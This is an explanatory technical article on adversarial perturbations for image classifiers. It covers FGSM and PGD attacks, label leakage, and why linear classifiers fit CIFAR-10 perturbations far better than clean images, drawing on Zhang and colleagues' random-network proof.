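# Why adversarial perturbations are easier to fit than clean images, and what this says about non-robust features

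## Adversarial perturbations, linear classifiers and features

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a given neural network misclassify it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice, yet the network switches from a right answer to a wrong one, often with high confidence. Random noise causes such errors far less often, even when it is much stronger than the perturbation. Other networks also tend to misclassify the same adversarial example, even when they have a different architecture and were trained on different images.

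Researchers have mostly studied adversarial perturbations one at a time, asking why a particular change to a picture fools a particular network. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, studied them as a collection. They computed a perturbation for every picture in a training set, discarded the pictures, gave each perturbation a class label, and trained a very simple classifier on the resulting perturbation dataset. The classifier does much better on this dataset than on the pictures themselves, which is surprising because the pictures show recognizable things like cats and trucks, while the perturbations look like static.

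### Images, scores and the loss

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers from every class. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, so a picture consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Programs usually divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A picture can also be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The unaltered pictures are the clean data.

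A classifier is a function that maps those 3,072 numbers to one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the classifier's answer. In a neural network, the function consists of many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The weights are the network's parameters, written θ. The most common network in this research is ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. Its "skip connections" add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, which makes deep networks easier to train.

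Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the total. An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has three classes (cat, chicken and dog) and logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. To judge how good that output is, one needs the correct label, and the usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class:

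$$\ell = -\log p(\text{correct class}).$$

If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.30.

Training lowers this loss using the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the loss changes as each quantity in the calculation increases. For the logits, the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. For the chicken picture, that makes (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so raising the chicken logit would lower the loss, and raising either of the others would increase it. An algorithm called backpropagation then uses these numbers to compute the gradient for earlier layers, working backwards one layer at a time.

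During training, backpropagation stops at the parameters, which the training program adjusts while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture instead, so backpropagation continues to the input. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, this produces the gradient $\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)$, a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each brightness value. Each number measures how much the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

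### From a gradient to a perturbation

The plainest attack takes one step along this gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta \, \nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta).$$

The second term is the perturbation, and η sets its size. Zhang and colleagues work with this version in their proofs.

The size of a perturbation must be limited, because an attacker who could change a picture at will could replace a cat with a truck. The limit is written ε, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values may move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The L2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1.74 would permit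 that perturbation, but it would also let an attacker switch three values from zero to full brightness and leave the other 3,069 unchanged.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the best single step under an L∞ limit. If the loss were exactly linear near the picture, the attacker would gain most by moving every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Only the signs of the gradient matter then:

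$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In its best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. That was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classified a photograph of a panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that tiny changes to an input matter because their effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of *n* input values, with weights of average size *m*, FGSM moves each value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score shifts by ε*mn*. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is about 0.96. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017 (if the weights are all of similar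 size), which is about fifty-five times smaller. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and part of their evidence was that such a simple attack works.

A single step does rely on the gradient at the starting point staying accurate all the way to the limit, and often it does not. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Their steps changed each value by one brightness level, and for a limit of 8 levels their rule called for ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the same procedure from random starting points near the picture, under the name that has stuck, projected gradient descent or PGD:

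$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^{t}, y; \theta))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Suppose α is 2/255, ε is 8/255 and the attack starts at the original image. A value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit at the fourth step and stays there. Further steps change only values whose gradient changes sign during the attack. FGSM is the special case of one step with α equal to ε.

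Taking several steps makes the attack stronger. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an error rate of 63 to 69% under FGSM, and of more than 99% under a multi-step attack that aims at a chosen wrong class. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes FGSM as needing little computation but prone to underestimate how vulnerable a network is, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

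### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attacks so far have been untargeted, meaning that the attacker only wants the network to be wrong. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the limit that maximizes the loss $\ell(x + \delta, y)$, where $y$ is the image's true label, but doesn't choose which wrong class the network predicts. Kurakin and colleagues found the results rather uninteresting on ImageNet, where a network might just mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

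In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance, the target label $y'$, and minimizes $\ell(x + \delta, y')$. The formulas for FGSM and PGD stay the same, except that the target label replaces the original one and the step goes down the gradient instead of up. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and got mistakes like a dog classified as an airplane.

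For the chicken picture, an untargeted attack looks for pixel changes that move the logits along (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), which lowers chicken and raises both rivals a little. With dog as the target label, the gradient at the logits is (0.21, 0.69, −0.90), and descending it pushes dog up strongly and the other two down. Both attacks need a label before the gradient can be computed.

Each perturbation in a perturbation dataset appears without its image and needs its own label. Zhang and colleagues give an untargeted perturbation the original label of its image and a targeted one its target label. The target is always the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, so a targeted perturbation computed from a cat image is labeled "deer", and one computed from a truck, the last class, is labeled "airplane", the first.

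### Linear classifiers and linear separability

A linear classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the picture's values plus a constant, with no hidden layers. In symbols, $f(x) = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the picture's values written as a vector. For CIFAR-10, $x$ has 3,072 values and $W$ has ten rows of 3,072 weights, one row per class, as in the lecture slides of Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025). Each row acts as a kind of template for its class, so the score is high when the picture is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative.

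With only two classes, labeled +1 and −1, one can picture the whole thing geometrically. A dataset is linearly separable if some fixed direction $v$ puts every example on the correct side:

$$y \, \langle v, x \rangle > 0 \quad \text{for every example } (x, y).$$

The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum $v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots$. If the points (2, 1) and (1, 3) have the label +1, and (−1, −2) and (−2, 0) have the label −1, then the direction $v$ = (1, 1) gives sums of 3 and 4 for the first pair and −3 and −2 for the second. This dataset is therefore separable, and the boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to $v$. A dataset with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) labelled +1 and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) labelled −1 is not separable, because $v_1 + v_2$ would have to be positive for the first point and negative for the second. Adding a constant, which lets the line miss the origin, does not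 help. With ten classes, a dataset is separable if some $W$ and $b$ give every example its highest score in the correct class.

Linear classifiers are poorly suited to photographs. Shifting the camera changes every pixel, and a single template of weights has to cover cats of many colors and poses, in different lighting and against different backgrounds. In 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of up to 3,072 linearly independent points. CIFAR-10 has about sixteen times that many training images, so the high number of dimensions doesn't guarantee a fit, and a linear classifier that gets them all right has found something systematic. Zhang and colleagues could therefore use a linear classifier's training accuracy to measure how close a dataset is to being linearly separable.

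### Features, robust and non-robust

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. How furry the animal looks is a feature, and so is the brightness of the top left pixel. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on clean data. A useful feature doesn't have to be one that a person could see or would think of, and a network trained only for accuracy will use whatever features correlate with the label.

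A non-robust feature is a useful feature that a small perturbation can spoil or reverse. Suppose that photographs of trucks tended to contain a faint checkered texture that changed pixel brightness by two levels, and that photographs of other things tended to contain the reverse of that texture. A classifier could use the texture to recognize trucks. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels could remove the texture from a truck picture and replace it with its reverse, and nobody would notice. A cat's ears and tail are more robust, since a change of eight levels will not remove them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they rely on non-robust features that really are in the data.

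On that view, a perturbation contains patterns that also help to classify clean pictures, so one might expect a classifier to learn from it. But a perturbation could also be easy to classify because the label used to compute it left a trace, whether or not that trace resembles anything in a clean picture.

Linear classifiers can fit adversarial perturbations more easily than clean images. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and reached a training accuracy of 49.9% on the clean images, 91.5% on untargeted perturbations and 100% on targeted ones. Earlier results gave reason to expect perturbations to have little structure. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the optimal perturbation for a simple linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and a person would not readily connect it with either digit. When Mądry and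 colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, the resulting perturbations all raised the loss by similar amounts but were about as far apart as random points would be, at angles close to 90 degrees. This does not exclude a shared pattern, because in thousands of dimensions two perturbations can be nearly perpendicular and still have a small component in common.

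## How much more easily perturbations are fitted than clean images

To measure the gap, researchers fit one linear classifier to the perturbations and another of the same kind to the clean images, then compare their training accuracies. Zhang and colleagues start with a network either trained on the CIFAR-10 training images or left at its random starting weights. They freeze it, compute one perturbation for each training image, and flatten each one into a list of 3,072 numbers before fitting the classifier.

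The linear classifier has 30,730 parameters and gets only the perturbations and their labels from the network. Zhang and colleagues fit it with 50 steps of L-BFGS, an optimization method that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and so usually needs far fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

Labeling the targeted perturbations with their original labels instead of their target labels would not change a linear classifier's accuracy. The target is always the next class, so the switch would only rename the classes, and reordering the rows of the classifier's weight matrix would account for this. If the attacker drew the targets at random, predicting the original label and predicting the target label would be different tasks.

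### Perturbations from a trained network

Yu and colleagues had already used nearly the same procedure in a study of data poisoning. They wanted to know what is common to methods that add faint perturbations to a training set so that a network trained on it fails on clean images. One method uses adversarial perturbations, which Yu and colleagues computed against a ResNet-18 with published code that takes 250 PGD steps per image. They also tested three other kinds of poisoning noise. In DeepConfuse, a second network learns to generate the perturbations. NTGA computes them against a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Error-minimizing noise lowers the loss, whereas an untargeted adversarial perturbation raises it.

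They fitted two simple models to each dataset, the linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer of 30 units. The training accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Input | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Targeted adversarial perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 100% |
| NTGA | 100% | 100% |
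| Error-minimizing noise | 100% | 100% |

The linear classifier got about 25,000 of the 50,000 clean images wrong, but only about 4,250 of the untargeted perturbations. Its accuracy was 41.6 percentage points higher on untargeted perturbations than on clean images, and 50.1 points higher on targeted ones. The two-layer network, which is still very small but has about three times as many parameters, correctly classified almost all of the untargeted perturbations that the linear classifier had missed, yet it still got three in ten of the clean images wrong. As far as this fit shows, the untargeted perturbations are close to linearly separable, but not completely.

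Before fitting, Yu and colleagues rescaled every perturbation to length 1. This probably made the fitting faster, since the raw values are tiny. It can't have made the data separable by a boundary through the origin, because multiplying a point by a positive number never changes the sign of its weighted sum.

Yu and colleagues also ruled out the network's piecewise linearity as the reason a linear classifier fits its perturbations so easily. ResNet-18 is normally piecewise linear because it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. This means that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. They replaced ReLU with Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and computed new perturbations. The linear classifier then reached 92.7% on untargeted perturbations and 100% on targeted ones.

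The first hint came when Yu and colleagues plotted the perturbations with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep neighbors together. Perturbations with the same label formed clumps, while clean images of different classes were mixed together. The plot is only suggestive, because linearly separable data can look thoroughly mixed in t-SNE, as Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, so the fitted accuracies are better evidence.

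### From untrained to adversarially trained networks

Yu and colleagues took their perturbations from a single trained network. Zhang and colleagues varied the training and found that the perturbations are easiest to classify when the network's weights have moved little from their random starting values. They report most of these results as curves.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an untrained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with a learning rate of 0.001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and they used a low one to imitate a network that stays near its starting point. Every ten epochs they saved a copy of the network, computed single-step perturbations against it and fitted a new linear classifier to them. The fit was perfect from the untrained network to the end of training. By then the ResNet classified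 all the training images correctly, so perturbations can be perfectly separable even when the network has learned to fit its training data.

Zhang and colleagues' theory gives guarantees for wide two-layer networks, so they trained two-layer convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The networks had widths of 4, 16, 64, 128 and 256, and were trained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. They reached only about 80% accuracy on the images, but the linear fit to their perturbations was almost perfect throughout training at every width, even 4, which is far below what the proof requires.

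At a learning rate of 0.1, a standard choice for ResNets, the weights move far from their initial values and the perturbations become less linearly separable as training continues. A linear classifier still fits them more easily than clean images, and a two-layer network still fits them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the shrinking errors of a well-trained network, and were able to offset it by flattening the softmax probabilities when they computed the perturbations. Yu and colleagues' 91.5% for untargeted perturbations is consistent with this, since they too used a normally trained ResNet-18.

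Zhang and colleagues tested stronger attacks than a single gradient step by running PGD with 5, 10 and 100 steps and a limit of 8/255 against fully trained networks. The number of steps made little difference to the linear fit. They repeated the test with adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples generated against them as they learn. The linear classifier fitted perturbations from these networks substantially better than those from normally trained ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarially trained networks keep larger errors on their training data, but they did not test that explanation separately.

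Zhang and colleagues also tried two other architectures, VGG11 and the wide ResNet WRN28-4, and an L2 limit of 0.5 in place of the L∞ limit. The results resembled those for ResNet-18, and they conclude that linear separability holds "universally for different architectures". Their experiments do not support so broad a claim. All of them used the learning rate of 0.001, at which ResNet-18 also gives a perfect fit, so they do not show how VGG11 or a wide ResNet behaves after normal training. The paper's conclusion is more careful and leaves further architectures as an open question.

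The targeted attacks, the two-layer networks, the other architectures and the L2 limit appear only in the 2023 version of the paper. Only the 2022 preprint has an experiment on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that linear classifiers fitted the perturbations with 100% accuracy, whether the network had been trained normally or adversarially. The linear classifier also did better on the clean images of CIFAR-100 than on those of CIFAR-10, although telling 100 classes apart is harder. They attribute this to the classifier having ten times as many parameters for CIFAR-100, because it needs a row of weights for every class.

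### How well a linear classifier can fit clean images

The gap may be smaller than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They say that a linear classifier does much better on perturbations than "the best linear classifier on the original dataset", but their clean-image figure is the accuracy of one classifier after 50 steps of fitting, and a better one might exist.

The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier has no poor local minima where an optimizer could get stuck. If the data are linearly separable, a long enough run will find a classifier that makes no errors. If they are not, the run settles at the lowest loss, but the classifier it finds may not have the fewest errors. Finding the one that does is computationally hard in general. A fit with no errors therefore proves that a dataset is separable, but 50% training accuracy shows only that at least 50% is possible.

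Later studies fitted the clean images again. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran L-BFGS for 500 steps, ten times as many as the original studies, and reached 53.9%. Their results varied by only about 0.02 points across ten repetitions, which suggests the fit had nearly converged. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, define a "linear separability rate" as the highest accuracy any linear model can reach on a dataset, but their 46.5% for CIFAR-10 also comes from training a single linear network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, got 48.0%.

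| Study | Clean images | Perturbations alone | Images with perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 49.9% | 91.5% untargeted, 100% targeted | not reported |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 53.9% | 100% targeted | 62.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 46.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong | 48.0% | not reported | 76.1% |

The clean-image figures vary by about seven points, and the gap between clean images and perturbations is several times larger. Slow optimization can account for only a small part of that gap. Neighboring pixels in a photograph have similar values, which makes the loss harder to minimize than it would be for noisier inputs, but the run that was ten times as long gained only four points over Yu and colleagues' result. A second study replicated the 100% for targeted perturbations, but these studies include no replication of the 91.5%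 for untargeted ones, which a longer run might raise.

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers fitted to whole adversarial examples rather than to perturbations alone. Hapuarachchi and Xiong point out that someone who downloads perturbed pictures has no clean copies to subtract, so they cannot isolate the perturbations. Both they and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a higher accuracy than on clean images, but far below the 100% for targeted perturbations alone, because the photograph is still there and is much stronger than the perturbation. Their figures of 76.1% and 62.4% are hard to compare because Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe an untargeted attack, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a targeted one, and the fitting procedures differ too. For images carrying NTGA noise, the two studies report very different accuracies, 99.8% and 31.5%, so figures for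 perturbed images deserve more caution than figures for perturbations alone.

The studies' results also conflict for clean CIFAR-100 images. Zhu and colleagues' linear network reached 31.7%, well below their 46.5% for CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues had found CIFAR-100 easier to fit. Both results can be right about the classifiers each group trained. But each figure is only a lower bound on how well a linear classifier can fit the data, so neither result shows which dataset the best possible one would fit more closely.

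### Whether the linear classifier could fit any labels

With 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier has no guarantee of fitting arbitrary labels, but it might still manage to. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how likely that is. Take *P* points in *N* dimensions and label each +1 or −1 by flipping a coin. The probability that some boundary through the origin separates them, as given in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), is

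$$p(N,P) = 2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no *N* or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Its right-hand side is also the probability of getting at most *N* − 1 heads in *P* − 1 coin flips. With *N* = 3,072, this probability is exactly one half at *P* = 6,144, twice the number of dimensions. It falls steeply around there, from about 97% for 6,000 points to about 2.5% for 6,300. For 50,000 points it is less than one in 10^10,000.

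The same argument applies to CIFAR-10's ten classes. If a linear classifier sorts all ten without error, the difference between its weights for "cat" and "dog" must separate the cats from the dogs, and likewise for every other pair. Each pair has 10,000 training examples, again well above the limit. With random labels, the chance of separating even one pair is less than one in 10^300. A linear classifier that fits all 50,000 perturbations must therefore be using a real connection between perturbations and labels. Spare capacity would also have helped with the clean images, which are just as numerous and have just as many dimensions.

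Cover's limit applies to labels that are independent of the points. A calculation in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that the limit can drop below two points per dimension when similar inputs have different labels. Photographs have this problem, since a cat and a dog on the same sofa may share more pixels than two cats in different rooms. The perturbations are easy to fit because those with the same label have something in common that a weighted sum can detect.

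The capacity argument does not work for CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. Any two classes together have 1,000 images, and a linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions can separate any 1,000 linearly independent points. This removes the simple proof that a single linear classifier could not fit all 100 classes with random labels, though it does not show that one could. The perfect fit to CIFAR-100 perturbations is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on CIFAR-10. The comparison with clean images is still evidence, because the same classifier, with 307,300 parameters, did not fit them as well.

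Faint noise that depends on the label is not always easy for a linear classifier to fit. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample in autoregressive perturbations, another kind of poisoning noise. These come from a formula instead of an attack on a network, and each class has its own rule for computing a pixel's value from the values of its neighbors. A small convolutional network can tell the classes apart, but the linear classifier reached only 39.6%, less than on clean images. A linear classifier needs something like the same pattern in the same place every time, which a rule about neighboring pixels does not have to produce. Adversarial perturbations evidently do contain such patterns, although nobody designed them to.

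### Accuracy on held-out perturbations

Zhang and colleagues also report a "test accuracy" for their linear classifiers, measured on perturbations of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that they computed with the same network and attack as the training perturbations. For slowly trained networks, the linear classifier classified the new perturbations well. They report that it also did so to some extent for normally and adversarially trained networks. The classifier has therefore learned a pattern that many perturbations share, and has not just memorized the 50,000 training perturbations. Zhang and colleagues infer that an attack adds a new and consistent signal to the whole dataset, even though it works on one image at a time.

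Test accuracy normally measures how well a classifier labels new images without access to their labels. Here, the attacker needs each test image's label to compute the perturbation, so the linear classifier is recovering a label that was used to make its input. It can do this without having learned anything about how cats differ from trucks.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that labels can be recovered from perturbations that have nothing to do with what the images depict. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a random pattern that raised or lowered every pixel value by 8/255, and added it to all the training images of that class. They then used the ten patterns as the weights of a linear classifier, without any training, and it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. It would presumably do as well on new images if someone who knew their labels had first added the right patterns.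 It would be useless on clean images, since the patterns are random.

Adversarial perturbations have structure, and some of it might also occur in clean images. But we would expect high accuracy on held-out perturbations whether or not it does. The targeted attacks don't settle the question, because the target is always the next class. When the linear classifier predicts "deer" for a perturbation computed from a cat, it could be using a trace of the deer label or something left over from the cat, and either would give the right answer every time. Applying the linear classifier to clean test images would be a more direct test, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report doing so.

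## How the label gets into the perturbation

An attacker computes a perturbation from the gradient of the loss, and the loss depends on the label. Let $z(x)$ be the ten logits that a network computes from a CIFAR-10 image $x$, and let $J(x)$ be their Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes as each pixel value increases. The table has ten rows of 3,072 numbers. Row $k$, written $g_k(x)$, is the gradient of the logit for class $k$ and has the same shape as an image.

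Let $p$ be the softmax probabilities and $e_y$ the one-hot label, a list with a 1 for class $y$ and a 0 for every other class. The gradient at the logits is $p - e_y$, as it was for the chicken picture, and backpropagation multiplies it by the Jacobian:

$$\nabla_x \ell = J(x)^\top (p - e_y) = \sum_k p_k\, g_k(x) - g_y(x).$$

The label enters only through $e_y$. The Jacobian and the probabilities depend only on the image and the network. For the chicken picture, the gradient is 0.21 $g_{\text{cat}}$ − 0.31 $g_{\text{chicken}}$ + 0.10 $g_{\text{dog}}$. If the attacker mislabeled the picture as a dog, the gradient would be 0.21 $g_{\text{cat}}$ + 0.69 $g_{\text{chicken}}$ − 0.90 $g_{\text{dog}}$. The coefficient of the labeled class is always negative, and the others are always positive because they are probabilities.

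A linear classifier can exploit this if the Jacobian changes little from image to image. In the extreme case, the network is itself linear and its Jacobian is the same weight matrix for every image, so all 50,000 perturbations are mixtures of the same ten patterns. If the patterns are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the ten coefficients of each mixture exactly. Reversing the signs of these coefficients gives scores that are positive only for the labeled class. The classifier can therefore fit the labels perfectly, regardless of how accurate the network's own predictions are.

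Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that the gradient at the output is also the prediction minus the target when the loss is the squared error, so none of this is specific to cross-entropy. The term "label leakage" goes back to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, which reported that one-step attacks leak information about the true label into the image. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a large extension of that idea.

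### A random network with one hidden layer

In most networks the Jacobian does change from image to image. Zhang and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can still recover the label when the network is untrained and has one hidden layer. Their network sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, with a single output:

$$f(x) = a^\top \sigma(Wx).$$

Here $W$ holds $d$ weights for each of the $m$ hidden units, one per input value, σ is ReLU, and $a$ holds the $m$ output weights. All the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/d$ in $W$ and $1/m$ in $a$. Every input has length $\sqrt d$, which keeps the hidden units' weighted sums and the output around 1 in size.

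The sigmoid function, $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns the output into a probability, and the loss is $-\log s(yf(x))$. Leaving out the step size, one step up the gradient gives the perturbation

$$r = -(1-s)\, y\, \nabla f(x),$$

where $s$ is short for $s(yf(x))$, the probability that the network assigns to the label. This is the earlier formula for two classes, with $\nabla f(x)$ in place of the Jacobian and $-(1-s)y$ in place of $p - e_y$. Since $1-s$ is always positive, the perturbation points along $\nabla f(x)$ when the label is −1 and in the opposite direction when it is +1.

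A linear classifier could do nothing with that if the gradients of different images pointed in unrelated directions. But all of them are sums of the same building blocks. If $w_k$ stands for the weights of hidden unit $k$, then

$$\nabla f(x) = W^\top D_x a = \sum_{k \text{ active}} a_k w_k.$$

A hidden unit is active if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. $D_x$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The image only determines which of the $m$ vectors $a_k w_k$ are included in the sum $W^\top D_x a$, and on average half of them are. The sum of all $m$ vectors is $W^\top a$, which is the same for every image.

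Theorem 3.1 of the paper takes the opposite of this vector, $v = -W^\top a$, as the separating direction. To check that it works, multiply the label by the weighted sum:

$$y\,\langle v, r\rangle = (1-s)\; a^\top W W^\top D_x a.$$

The label cancels because it appears twice and $y^2 = 1$. The perturbations are linearly separable if $a^\top W W^\top D_x a$ is positive for every image.

To see why it should be, split $W^\top a$ into the part that comes from active units, $u_{\text{on}}$, and the part that comes from inactive ones, $u_{\text{off}}$. The gradient is just $u_{\text{on}}$, so

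$$a^\top W W^\top D_x a = \langle u_{\text{on}} + u_{\text{off}},\; u_{\text{on}}\rangle = \|u_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \langle u_{\text{off}}, u_{\text{on}}\rangle.$$

The squared length of the whole vector $W^\top a$ is about 1, and half the units contribute half of it, so $\|u_{\text{on}}\|^2$ is about 1/2. The vectors $u_{\text{on}}$ and $u_{\text{off}}$ come from different random weights, and unrelated random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is close to 0. The total has a mean of exactly 1/2.

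### Two opposite cones

The active and inactive parts are perpendicular vectors of about equal length, and $W^\top a$ is the diagonal of the square they span. Every gradient $\nabla f(x)$ therefore lies at about 45 degrees to $W^\top a$. Perturbations with the label −1 lie in a cone around $W^\top a$, and those with the label +1 lie in the opposite cone, around $v$. The flat boundary through the origin, perpendicular to their shared axis, separates the two cones.

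Perturbations in the same cone can still look different from one another. If two images activate unrelated halves of the hidden units, they share a quarter of all units, and their gradients are about 60 degrees apart. A single gradient resembles noise, and the cones become visible only when one collects the gradients of many images. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that the gradient of such a network is almost exactly a Gaussian random vector, with only a tiny component along the image itself. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, gradient and image are typically within a degree or two of perpendicular. They wanted to know whether a single small step along this gradient changes the sign of the network's output, and proved that it does with probability approaching 1 as the network and the input grow.

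This argument does not require the label to match what the image shows. If an attacker chose each image's label by flipping a coin, a linear classifier could separate the perturbations by label just as well. The network is also untrained, so it cannot have learned patterns from images. The easy fit at initialization is therefore entirely label leakage, and the pattern the linear classifier uses comes from the network's random weights.

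This also explains the high accuracy on held-out perturbations. The direction $v$ depends only on the weights, so it works as well for test images as for training images if the attacker uses the same network for both. A classifier fitted by L-BFGS may not find exactly $v$, but a direction that works for both sets of images does exist.

Zhang and colleagues prove the theorem for two classes only. With ten classes, the network has ten random output vectors $a_1, \dots, a_{10}$, and the natural classifier has the rows $-W^\top a_k$. By the same calculation, the dot product of $W^\top a_k$ and the gradient of logit $j$ is about 1/2 if $k = j$ and about 0 otherwise. The classifier's ten scores are then roughly half of $e_y - p$. If an untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the labeled class scores about 0.45 and the others about −0.05. This is a sketch rather than a proof, but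 it is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 perturbations from untrained networks are perfectly separable.

### From one image to a whole dataset

A mean of 1/2 is not enough, since a single image with a negative value would spoil the separation. Zhang and colleagues first treat the entries of $D_x$ as coin flips that have nothing to do with the weights, and print the variance of $a^\top W W^\top D_x a$ as

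$$\frac{5}{4m} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{2}{md}.$$

Direct calculation gives $3/(4d)$ instead of their $1/d$, and a slightly different last term, but neither difference affects what follows. For a network with 3,072 inputs and, say, 4,096 hidden units, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.025, which puts zero about 20 standard deviations below the mean.

Whether that is safe depends on how one bounds the risk. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the chance of landing at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean to $1/k^2$, or about 0.0025 per image here. Because all the images share the same random weights, their failures are not independent, so the usual way to cover a whole dataset is the union bound, which adds up the risks of all the images. For 50,000 images the sum is about 126, which is useless as a bound on a probability.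 Even for 400 images the sum would reach 1 and guarantee nothing. In general, this approach needs many more input dimensions than images, and CIFAR-10 has far fewer.

Sums of many independent random numbers usually stray from their mean much less often than Chebyshev's inequality allows. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the parts of the sum separately, using sharper inequalities for Gaussian variables and their products. They show that $a^\top W W^\top D_x a$ exceeds 1/32 for all $n$ images with a probability of at least

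$$1 - 3Cn\,(e^{-c_1 d} + e^{-c_2 m}).$$

The number of images $n$ still multiplies the risk, but the exponentials shrink so quickly that $d$ and $m$ only need to grow in proportion to $\log n$.

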